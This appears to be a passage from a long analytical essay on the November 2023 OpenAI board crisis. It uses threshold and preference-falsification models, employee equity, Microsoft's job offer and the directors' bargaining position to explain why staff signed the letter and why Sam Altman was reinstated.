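In a 1978 paper, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a crowd can end up doing something that hardly any of its members would have started. Each person in such a model has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before joining looks better to that person than holding back. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 30 waits for 30 others.

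Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but it works equally well for a letter. Suppose the 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. These figures are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. The person with threshold 0 signs first. That one name is enough for the person with threshold 1, two names are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

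If the employee with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the letter would stop at one name. The person with a threshold of 0 would still sign, but nobody else would sign after seeing only one name. Two people would now be waiting for a second signature, and neither would provide it.

The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. A survey of everyone beforehand would find no difference worth reporting, yet everyone in the first group signs the letter and only one person in the second does. Granovetter warned against inferring what the members of a crowd want from what the crowd does.

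Executives who sign early can keep the signing from stalling. If the second group gains one executive who signs regardless of what anybody else does, the letter has two names, and the two people waiting for two names sign. That makes four, so the people with thresholds of 3 and 4 sign, and the signing continues through the rest of the group.

A wider gap between thresholds takes more executives' signatures to bridge. Suppose that all nine people with thresholds from 1 to 9 become cautious and wait for ten names. Without any executives, the one willing signer would remain alone. Five executives would raise the total only to six, and it would stop there. Nine executives would raise it to ten, and everyone else would follow.

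In practice it might take fewer than nine. Granovetter also considered cases in which people give more weight to a friend's example than to a stranger's, and employees may well give more weight to a boss's. If they count each executive's name as three ordinary ones, three executives are enough to close the same gap.

A senior signature can also lower the number of names an employee waits for before signing. If the chief technology officer may be about to leave, the company becomes a worse place to stay, so an employee who would have waited for 200 names might now wait for 50. A manager who signs also shows the team that they won't get in trouble with that manager for signing.

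This bears on whether a better-prepared board could have kept the staff. If Murati had defended the dismissal on Friday, the letter would have lacked its first signatory, and some cautious employees would have waited longer. In a chain like Granovetter's, one missing person can stop everything, but only a wide gap would have stopped this one. Several other executives would probably have signed without her, and the people who posted hearts over the weekend were hardly waiting for permission. Her support for the board would probably have slowed the signing and lowered the final count, but a majority would probably still have signed. Even a slower, smaller response might have helped the directors, who were trying to outlast the staff's threat to quit.

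### Staying off an almost complete list

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for what people do when social pressure leads them to publicly state views they do not hold. People can see only one another's public positions, so everyone who hides a doubt makes the consensus look stronger and gives the next doubter more reason to hide theirs. Kuran used this to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe seemed secure until shortly before they fell in 1989.

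Each new signature on the letter made abstaining riskier, even if nobody threatened anyone, because the names were visible and anyone who knew the staff could work out who had not signed. When 100 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, an abstainer was one of 670 people, most of whom might not have seen the letter yet. At 650 signatures there were 120 abstainers. At 747 there were 23, and anyone with a staff directory could have listed them in a few minutes.

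The likely outcomes added to the pressure to sign. By Monday, Altman looked likely to run either OpenAI or the Microsoft group that most of the staff said they might join. "We are all going to work together some way or other", he posted that day. Abstaining could benefit an employee only if the directors won and the company survived. Even then, signing was fairly safe, since no new chief executive could punish 97% of the staff.

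A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared abstaining to joining "a public short list of people who don't like the boss". The commenter also recalled the Anticharter, a declaration that people in communist Czechoslovakia were afraid not to sign because they might lose their jobs. The commenter had no inside information about OpenAI, and the comparison exaggerates the danger. Rival companies were trying to hire OpenAI's researchers that same Monday, so a researcher who fell out with Altman could expect to find other work. An abstainer risked losing a job at OpenAI and the colleagues there, which is a lot to lose, but less than a Czech teacher risked in 1977.

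It is hard to tell which signatures were insincere, because signers did not have to say they trusted Altman. Someone who distrusted him but preferred his return to the company's collapse could sign honestly. Preference falsification, in Kuran's sense, applies only to employees who signed even though, on balance, they wanted the directors to stay or Altman to stay out.

### Reports of fear and of sincere support

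Toner has made the strongest public claim that some employees were afraid to oppose Altman. In a May 2024 interview, reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said that "how scared people are to go against Sam" had been under-reported. She said that employees had seen him retaliate against critics, and that those with bad experiences of him found it very hard to object once colleagues began calling for his return, because he could make their lives miserable if he stayed in power.

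She also said that people inside the company were given a false choice from early on: either Altman would come back at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or OpenAI would be destroyed. The eventual settlement matched neither option. An employee who believed these were the only two options could dislike Altman's conduct and still sign without fearing him.

In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), a podcast interview, Toner called the silence of Altman's critics a collective action problem. Each critic had an interest in keeping quiet as long as they expected him to keep his power, so the criticism never came out, however many critics there were. This is close to Kuran's argument, and it gives one reason the timing of the board's explanation mattered. A critic might have spoken on Friday afternoon, when Altman had just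 lost his power, but by Sunday night he looked likely to win.

Toner had first-hand evidence that some executives concealed their views, because she had heard senior people complain about Altman in private and then watched them play down their complaints. She is badly placed to judge whether the several hundred engineers and researchers below them were sincere, because she had much less contact with them and, having lost her board seat, has a motive to believe they were not.

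Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, responded to Helen Toner's 2024 interview by saying that over 95% of employees, including senior leadership, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. The figure is right, but it does not refute Toner's claim that fear was part of the reason so many signed, since frightened employees would also have signed in very high numbers.

Some employees gave similar accounts to Business Insider in December 2023. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* reports that a former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff and that others felt pressure to sign. Another summary of the same reporting, Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, says "many" employees felt pressured. These people had less reason than Toner to discredit the letter, but reporters had found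 them by looking for people willing to talk, so we can't tell from "many" what share of the 747 signers felt pressured.

The evidence of real support is at least as good. Brockman recalled that people streamed out of the office, and that employees cancelled their Thanksgiving plans and crowded into houses and back gardens around the Bay Area to make speeches about what to do next. He is hardly a neutral source, since they were campaigning for his return as well as Altman's, but people do not usually give up a holiday to avoid standing out.

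The enthusiasm at those gatherings could also add to the pressure on employees who had doubts. Someone in a back garden full of colleagues making speeches would have found it awkward to voice those doubts, and more awkward to go home and not sign.

Others may have signed out of anger at the directors alone, without loving or fearing Altman. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who worked in finance, imagined an employee thinking, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" This is an outsider's guess, but it fits the complaints about process in the letter the employees signed.

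The reports do not show how many signers were enthusiastic and how many were reluctant. The order of signing would help a little, since enthusiasts tend to sign early and reluctant people late, but it would also depend on who was awake in the early hours of the morning. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that a committed group of some size started the signing and that an unknown number of later signers would not have signed in a secret ballot.

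### Sutskever signs against his own decision

Sutskever's name appeared on the letter at about 5 a.m. on Monday, roughly eight hours after he had told the staff Altman would not return. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", he wrote on X, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He was still a director, so he had signed a demand for his own resignation, but he did not say he would leave the board.

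People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had been pressing Ilya Sutskever all weekend to change sides. He faced a kind of direct personal pressure that most signers did not, because he was one of four people who could reverse the decision and the only one of them who worked in the building.

He gave a different reason in May 2026, when he testified, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," as Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* reports. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", the long, desperate pass an American football team throws when it is about to lose. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026) makes clear that he was answering a question about why he changed his mind, though some readers have taken the phrase to describe the dismissal. He also told the court that he felt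 he had put his life into OpenAI, WIRED reported.

The deposition supports this explanation. Sutskever was asked whether he had agreed with Toner that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be, but that "at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No'". As far as his testimony shows, the directors had never settled this question before the vote. He had joined them to replace a chief executive, and by Monday he believed they would lose the company if they stood by the decision.

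Musk's lawyer suggested a less flattering motive, asking whether Sutskever had worried that weekend about losing his equity in OpenAI. "I was not concerned," he said. His own lawyer then instructed him not to say how much he had thought the equity was worth, so the denial is hard to test. It is at least consistent with his conduct, since someone who cared mainly about the value of his shares would have had good reason not to vote for the dismissal.

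If his account is true, Sutskever did not falsify his preferences by signing. He still thought Altman had lied, but he preferred Altman's return to the end of OpenAI, and he could sign the letter asking for that return without retracting his accusation. His public apology was more misleading than his signature, because readers could easily have taken it to mean that he no longer believed the accusations in his memo.

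After Sutskever changed sides, the three directors who still supported the dismissal were a majority of the four who remained. But none of the three worked at OpenAI, and the two insiders who had supplied most of their evidence had now both signed the letter calling for them to resign.

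## Employee shares, the planned share sale and Microsoft's job offer

The staff who signed the letter on Monday were weeks away from a chance to sell part of their stake in OpenAI. Investors led by Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, had offered to buy employees' holdings at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft then offered the employees jobs, so they had money at stake whether they stayed or left.

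### What employees owned

Start-ups usually pay their staff partly in shares or share options. OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units, which were claims on the future profits of the capped-profit company. Sherwood News compares them to the "profit interest units" used at other companies. OpenAI capped the units' value at ten times the original, so an employee who received $2 million in units could sell them for at most $20 million.

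OpenAI had not yet made a profit, so in practice a unit was worth whatever somebody would pay for it. Employees could not sell units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy from existing holders, and OpenAI decided when to hold one and who could take part. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that OpenAI had already completed a tender offer that began in autumn 2022, alongside talks to raise billions from Microsoft. By November 2023, employees had seen colleagues sell units for cash.

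### A sale weeks from closing

The Thrive offer was due to end at the beginning of December, and the investors had not yet wired the money, according to Fortune (2023). The sale looked more likely to go through when Altman looked more likely to return. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information, a technology news site, that they expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. That night, with staff working to bring Altman back, the sale looked safe again. On Monday, after Microsoft announced that it was hiring him, Fortune called the deal "as good as dead" unless he returned. After he was reinstated, The Information reported that the sale was back on track.

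The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders. An estimate from that week, discussed below, put the staff's holdings at $25 billion or more, so a $1 billion sale would have turned at most about 4% of them into cash. The value of the unsold shares also depended on whether anyone would still buy at the $86 billion valuation.

A typical employee's stake is hard to estimate. Dividing $25 billion among roughly 770 people gives about $32 million each, but founders and early employees held far more than recent recruits, so most employees probably had much less. One published example of an OpenAI job offer included $2 million in units.

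It is also unclear who could sell in 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that sellers in a 2024 sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank needed stock units more than two years old, and that about 400 current and former employees qualified. In a 2025 sale, sellers needed at least two years' service, according to Fortune (2025). If a similar rule applied in 2023, nobody who had joined since the launch of ChatGPT could have sold that December. Former employees were not necessarily excluded, since the three people who spoke to The Information had already left.

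### Sutskever's $4 billion

Sutskever had one of the largest stakes, judging by a text that Lightcap sent to Altman and Nadella while Microsoft was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff. Lightcap wrote that paying the employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including the units Sutskever had already earned. The $4 billion difference became public in January 2026, when *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) and other reports covered the texts.

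The share sale under way that week valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so the staff's $29 billion in holdings came to about a third of the company and Sutskever's to just under 5%. Those proportions are much more plausible than the one implied by Siegler in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, who compares the $29 billion with a valuation of the same amount, which would imply that the staff owned the whole company.

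Sutskever testified that he was "not concerned" about losing this equity, but the question was about the Saturday after the dismissal, when the sale looked safe by nightfall. He signed the letter early on Monday, after talks had failed and Altman had accepted a job at Microsoft. His denial may be true of Saturday without applying to when he changed sides.

His vote to dismiss Altman only weeks before the sale is weaker evidence that he didn't care about money than it looks, because he had not expected a strong reaction from the staff and so may not have thought the vote would threaten the sale. He told the court that he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). That supports his account of himself, but someone who would give up a salary for work he believed in might still care about losing $4 billion.

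### What Microsoft promised

An outside option is what a party can get by leaving, and it determines how much that party can demand in return for staying. On Friday, OpenAI's employees had good outside options individually because AI researchers were in demand, but they had no obvious way to leave together until Microsoft gave them one over the weekend.

According to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, at 8.25 on Saturday evening. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. In his public announcement on Sunday night, Nadella named only Altman and Brockman and referred to the others as "colleagues".

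The staff letter went further than Nadella had in public, saying that Microsoft had assured the drafters of "positions for all OpenAI employees" at the new subsidiary. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) noted that evening that Microsoft had not commented on any plan to hire everyone. The letter's sentence about jobs did not mention pay or what would happen to employees' units.

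On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said publicly that Microsoft would match the compensation of every OpenAI employee who resigned to join it. By then 747 people had already signed the employee letter, so the public promise cannot explain their signatures, though some may have heard about matching privately.

Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on the team at roughly $25 billion. That is nearly twice the $13 billion it had invested in OpenAI over four years. Microsoft could have spread the cost by paying in its own shares over several years, as the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis guessed at the time. It predicted packages of $10 million or more for people who had been at OpenAI for several years.

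Microsoft's job offer was worth taking seriously because the company had the money, had done the legal work, and badly wanted to keep OpenAI's staff away from its rivals. Nadella testified that the plan was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and "go to our competition".

Employees still had little to rely on beyond public statements. The Decoder reported that Nadella described OpenAI's staff as already in the process of coming on board, without explaining what that meant. It was also unclear which units Microsoft would replace. GeekWire describes the $25 billion as covering pay and unvested equity, but Lightcap's text included Sutskever's vested units in the higher total. If Microsoft did not replace an employee's vested units, the employee would have left with a claim on the profits of a company that had just lost most of its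 staff.

### Who wanted to go

Nobody has published a count of the employees who would actually have moved to Microsoft. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". On Sunday night, after the board had chosen Shear, dozens announced that they were leaving. But some employees later called the threat a bluff and said they had not wanted to work for Microsoft at all.

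These accounts are compatible, because employees could want to follow Altman without wanting to join Microsoft. Scott was describing people who promised to resign before Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many of them had chosen a small company over a very large one, and would presumably have gone to Microsoft only if Altman could not return to OpenAI. Their reluctance made little difference to the board, which would lose any employee who went to Microsoft, willingly or not.

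Other companies made offers too. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and extended the offer to any employee whose US visa was at risk. A foreign worker who leaves a job can lose the right to stay in the country. People at Meta and Nvidia also advertised vacancies.

Benioff's offer was more explicit about pay than anything Microsoft had yet said publicly, but it was much less useful as a threat against the board. It was mainly for researchers, who had to resign before joining Salesforce's AI team. Until that Monday, the team had been advertising four jobs and two internships. Microsoft's offer let people sign first and decide later, and it would have kept them with their colleagues and Altman.

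### One employee's choice

An example shows how far money can explain the signatures. Its figures are invented, except for the $2 million holding, which matches the published job offer.

Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in units and could sell all of them in the Thrive sale. She thinks the sale has a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returns and a 30% chance if he does not, and that her units are worthless if it fails. His return would raise the expected value of her units from $600,000 to $1.8 million, a gain of $1.2 million. If all 770 employees were in her position, their combined expected gain would be about $924 million, which would give them as a group a strong financial reason to want Altman back.

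But the engineer is deciding whether to add her name to a letter that hundreds have already signed. If the chance that her signature changes the board's decision is 1 in 10,000, her expected gain from signing is $1.2 million divided by 10,000, or $120. If she doesn't sign, Altman will probably come back anyway, and she can sell her units at the same price as everyone else.

Signing takes a minute and has almost no downside, so $120 might be reason enough, but so might any other small reason, such as not wanting to let down the colleague at the next desk. Suppose she also sees a 2% chance that staying off the list will cost her $50,000 in future pay under a restored Altman. That is an expected loss of $1,000, more than eight times the $120 she expects to gain through the sale. Avoiding this loss is also a financial motive, but it comes from her colleagues' signatures and would exist even if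 she owned no units.

Money can explain the leaders' signatures better than those of the several hundred people who followed, because the leaders had more influence over the outcome. An executive whose early signature brought in many others might have had a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the matter, for an expected gain of $12,000 on the same $2 million holding. For Sutskever, with a $4 billion holding and the same odds for the sale, Altman's return would have been worth $2.4 billion, so even a 1 in 100 chance of bringing it about would have been worth $24 million.

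Microsoft's offer complicates this. Suppose the engineer would move to Microsoft if the sale failed without Altman, and that Microsoft might replace her $2 million. The table shows her expected payout, depending on how likely she thinks Microsoft is to replace the full amount.

| Her trust in a full match | If Altman returns | If he does not return | Gain from his return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
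| 50% | $1.8 million | $1.3 million | $0.5 million |
| Complete | $1.8 million | $2.0 million | −$0.2 million |

The more an OpenAI employee trusted Microsoft to match the value of her units, the more easily she could threaten to leave, and the less she needed Altman back at OpenAI to protect her money. If she trusted Microsoft completely, she would have done slightly better financially by leaving. An employee who pressed for Altman's return must therefore have doubted that Microsoft would pay in full or cared about something other than the units. Microsoft's terms were vague on Monday, so doubt alone could explain much of the pressure for his return.

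### Whether equity bought the staff's support

Employee shares arguably weakened the board's control of OpenAI. The founders had denied investors a vote so that profit would not determine who ran the company. But to hire people whom Google and others also wanted, they paid employees partly in claims on profit. By 2023, several hundred employees, without whom OpenAI could not operate, stood to lose money if the board did something that scared off buyers for their shares. The board had no safeguard against this pressure comparable to the limit on investors' votes.

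Fortune describes share sales as an important way for start-ups to keep talented staff without a stock market listing. An employee waiting for the next sale has a reason to stay and to dislike anything that might delay it. After Altman's return, Fortune (2023) wrote that each employee would have to ask whether they supported OpenAI's original mission or "a lot of people getting rich", a phrase Altman had used earlier that year.

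Someone who cared only about the work would have behaved in much the same way, which weakens this argument. If OpenAI collapsed, the units would be worthless, but the research teams would also break up and years of work might be lost or pass to another company. An employee who owned no units could sign to prevent that. The signers complained in their letter that the directors had jeopardised their work, but people with either motive would write this.

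Comparing employees who could sell in December with those who could not would help separate the two motives, but nearly everyone signed. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of the 770 employees had joined too recently to sell. Only 23 people did not sign, so at least 177 of those 200 would have signed. If the real number was anywhere near 200, people did not need a payout that December to sign. Money may still have mattered, since the newer employees also owned units and hoped to sell them one day.

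Many people would have had both motives and no need to choose between them, because bringing Altman back in November 2023 served both. Brockman described a similar mix of motives in testimony about an earlier period. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers confronted him with a diary entry in which he had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He answered that the mission came first and that the money was secondary but "definitely mattered".

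So the units made it easier for employees to do what many of them may have wanted to do anyway. The argument from equity is strongest as a claim about the problem the board faced. Even if the directors had found a successor whom the staff liked, they would still have had to persuade hundreds of employees that their units would keep their value.

### The exit agreements

Employees who left OpenAI in 2023 probably risked more than they knew. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested units. Those who signed also had to keep the agreement's existence secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose units that made up most of his family's wealth.

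Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' units, including the power to exclude them from tender offers. He may have signed without reading closely, as chief executives often do, but critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the provision and told former employees that it would not enforce it.

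Most of the people who signed the staff letter probably did not know about these terms. OpenAI presented the agreement to departing employees, and those who accepted it could not warn their former colleagues. Some executives and personnel staff must have known, and a few employees may have heard rumours, but there is no good evidence that the terms were common knowledge in November 2023. They are therefore a poor explanation for why people signed the letter.

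If employees had known this, their threat would probably have been weaker. Resigning would have put their vested units at risk as well as their unvested ones, and they would have had more reason to ask exactly what Microsoft meant to replace. The company held the power to cancel units, and the board still controlled the company that weekend. The directors could in principle have reminded the staff of this power, though doing so would have enraged people they needed to keep. No public evidence suggests that they considered it, or even knew they had the power.

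## How investors, executives and directors bargained over Altman's return

The directors agreed on Tuesday night to take Altman back because people outside the board could remove most of what made OpenAI worth governing. The directors still had all the legal powers they had used to dismiss him on Friday. Nobody had outvoted them, no court had ordered them to act, and no investor had gained the right to replace them.

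### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

According to The American Bazaar, Nadella admitted in court that Microsoft had no formal authority over OpenAI. But OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers and was counting on money Microsoft had not yet paid. Quartz (2026) puts Microsoft's investments at $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of that $10 billion, and that much of the total would come as computing credit instead of cash.

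On Saturday, *Forbes* reported that some investors hoped to make the directors' position untenable through a revolt by senior researchers, a halt to Microsoft's computing credits and perhaps a lawsuit. The researchers did revolt, but no public evidence suggests that Nadella threatened to withhold computing.

Microsoft had good reason not to cut OpenAI off, because it needed OpenAI almost as much as OpenAI needed it. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported from the trial that he described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In a January 2023 memo, Brad Smith had projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Cutting OpenAI off would have put that return at risk and damaged Microsoft's own products.

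Microsoft could make a better threat because it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Semafor reported that Microsoft could keep running the existing models on its own servers if the partnership broke down, and on Monday Nadella told Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights it needed to carry on alone. The licence did not supply people who could build the next model, but by offering to hire OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could hope to bring the models, computers and researchers together in a company that the nonprofit board did not control.

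Nadella described the offer as defensive. He said he made it because employees were planning to quit en masse, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. He also worried that Altman or members of the team would join a rival such as Google or start a competitor, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports. Whatever his motive, the offer put the same pressure on the directors, who until then could hope that angry employees would look at the alternatives and stay.

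The board could in theory have ended Microsoft's licence by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. But few people would have believed that OpenAI's 2023 models were AGI, and Microsoft could have challenged the declaration in court while the staff left.

### What the other investors could threaten

Reuters reported on Monday that some investors were exploring a lawsuit against the board. Their case was weak because they had agreed in advance that the mission came before their returns. Even a weak lawsuit could be unpleasant for the three directors with other jobs, who would have to hand over their messages and might wait years for a judge to clear them.

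Reporters also heard that some investors were considering writing down their stakes to zero. This would not have taken any money out of OpenAI, but it would have shown potential investors that existing backers considered the company worthless, a serious problem for a business that needs billions of dollars for computing.

Thrive Capital could apply the most direct pressure because it had not yet paid for the employees' units and could still set conditions for doing so. According to *The New Yorker*, Thrive put its investment on hold within hours of the dismissal and suggested that it would complete the deal only if Altman returned. Its founder, Josh Kushner, later said, "We just immediately went to war."

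None of this was improper in itself. An investor may decline to buy into a company that has just lost its chief executive, and most would at least pause. But when a company has to keep raising money, each funding round gives investors without votes a chance to influence who runs it.

### Altman's government-in-exile

Altman has said that he was ready to accept the firing until other people fought back and drew him in. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, contrasts this with *The New Yorker*'s account, in which Altman flew home to San Francisco the day he was fired and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The investor Ron Conway, the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane and Chesky joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day. Lawyers worked in a room next to Altman's bedroom. He says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

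Both versions may be partly true. At half past two on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He wrote this after a weekend of organised effort to get his job back, but he may have had second thoughts.

The directors had said so little about the firing that the campaign could supply its own explanation. Lehane urged Altman to fight aggressively on social media, and Chesky passed criticism of the board to Swisher. Lehane has maintained that the firing was a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. That theory was wrong about the directors' stated reasons.

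Nadella got much of his information from Altman's side. He said later that he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". He talked to Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, OpenAI investor and former OpenAI board member. Hoffman called around to find out whether Altman had committed a clear offence, such as embezzlement or sexual harassment, and found nothing, but a search for such offences would not have revealed a pattern of misleading colleagues and directors. Hoffman also suggested to Nadella that "effective-altruism craziness" might be the cause of the firing.

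Nadella's messages suggest that he was closer to a party on Altman's side than to the mediator described in press reports. He and Altman edited a public statement together by text. He also joined Altman in rejecting an offer from the other side, which a mediator does not usually do. Field reports that on Sunday night Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had replied that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing "plan b".

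Altman's main demand was that the directors who had fired him resign. He could hold out because he had a job at Microsoft if the talks failed. Someone with knowledge of the conversation told *The New Yorker* that Altman warned Murati his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage the reputations of Murati and others who had acted against him. Altman does not recall this. If he said it, Murati had a personal reason to want the fight to end, although she has always said she was trying to protect the company.

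### The directors run out of alternatives

The directors first replaced Altman with Murati, but by Sunday she was trying to rehire him. Altman texted her to ask whether D'Angelo knew, and she said yes. The directors could overrule her, since the chief executive answered to the board, but they could hardly keep an interim chief executive who was using the job to bring back the previous one.

The directors had trouble finding anyone else to be chief executive. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI reportedly turned them down, but Emmett Shear accepted. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and many employees probably saw him in much the same way.

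To reassure people, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, and that he was "not crazy enough to take this job" without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2023). A similar statement from the directors on Friday would have been useful. Shear also promised an investigation into how the dismissal had come about. On Tuesday, Bloomberg reported that he had told people he would not stay unless the board could explain its reasons in writing. The directors had replaced Murati partly because she would not defend their decision without a fuller justification, and Shear was asking for one within two days.

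Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors on Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. The Amodeis expressed excitement about the idea and raised practical problems with it.

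Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, though he was not certain that anyone had argued for it. The talks ended almost at once. The press reported that week that Dario Amodei had turned the board down, which is compatible with Sutskever's account of practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but one was probably that Anthropic had taken money from Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft's machines. OpenAI's staff would also have had to work under people who had left the company three years earlier.

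### The offer to let the company fail

The directors' remaining option was to hold out. Toner had already told the executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, and the employees complained of this in their letter. Her view made more sense as a bargaining position, because a threat to destroy the company would work only if the directors wanted to preserve it.

Suppose a director values a surviving OpenAI without Altman at 100, Altman's return at 40 and the company's collapse at 0 (the numbers are invented). If the chance of collapse is *p*, holding out is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). This is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 60%, so a director who thinks there is an even chance that the staff are bluffing should refuse. If better terms then raise the value of Altman's return to 60, the break-even point falls to 40%, and the same director should accept.

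A director who agreed with Toner would not value collapse at 0. If she valued it at 40, the same as Altman's return on the original terms, she would lose nothing by refusing those terms, however likely collapse was. After better terms raised the value of his return to 60, she would settle only if she thought the chance of collapse was above two-thirds.

For a few hours, the directors looked immovable. When Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the staff letter, she replied that it "wouldn't matter", that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and that they simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Sutskever did care, however, and early on Monday morning Murati texted Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". When Scott asked whether it was for real this time, she replied that it seemed so because Sutskever had signed the letter. The other three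 directors could still have outvoted him, but they had no successor whom the staff would follow.

Toner later described the choice as "Control Z", the keyboard shortcut for undo, or "the company falls apart". This suggests that by then she considered the threat real. It is less clear whether she still thought collapse would be acceptable, but the directors as a group evidently did not.

Letting OpenAI fail also had a practical drawback. If most of its researchers had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same work under Altman, using Microsoft's computers and licence. The nonprofit would have ended the work at OpenAI and given up its authority over the people who did it. Toner's answer makes most sense if OpenAI's failure would have stopped or slowed something dangerous, but by Monday it looked more likely to move the work to Microsoft.

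### How much of the threat was bluff

Murati has given the clearest statement that the danger was real. Without her intervention, she said in June 2026, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," according to the transcript in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reported her as saying that the company would have disintegrated if Altman had not come back. But her answer was about her own actions, which included more than helping Altman, though in practice she was working to bring him back.

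She added that there had been no transition plan, and that with hindsight she would have "paused more" to understand it before acting. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reads this partly as an admission that she was clear about her intentions but not about the consequences. This is awkward for her defence, because she accepted the job of running OpenAI without finding out how the directors meant to keep it together, and that caused some of the danger she says she saved the company from.

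The threat to resign may have been a bluff. Some employees later called it a bluff and did not want to work at Microsoft, and signers had said only that they "may" resign. The executives also had a strong reason to exaggerate, because they wanted Altman back and predicting the end of the company was their best argument.

Private messages are more useful here because the senders were not trying to frighten the directors. Later on Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the joint team, writing that it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk). By then she thought the board was about to resign, but she still feared losing people. She had some reason to stress the risk because she was asking Nadella for a favour, but he later testified that he had the same fear.

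So employees may have been largely bluffing about joining Microsoft, but their threat to leave was credible because other companies wanted OpenAI's researchers too. OpenAI could have been in serious trouble without losing all 747 signers. If a third of its 770 employees (about 257 people) had left, including most of those who knew how to train the largest models, the rest could have kept ChatGPT running for some time but would have struggled to build its successor.

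That outcome seems more likely than complete destruction. OpenAI would still have had its trained models, its customers and a famous product. Some employees would have waited a few weeks to see how Shear did, and might then have stayed. But the company would probably have lost its lead, and raising the next few billion dollars would have been very hard. "Imploded" is a little strong for this, though not by much if the company's purpose is to reach AGI first and do so safely. The directors could not find out how much of the threat was bluff without risking the company, and they had nobody reliable to ask.

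### Two theories of authority

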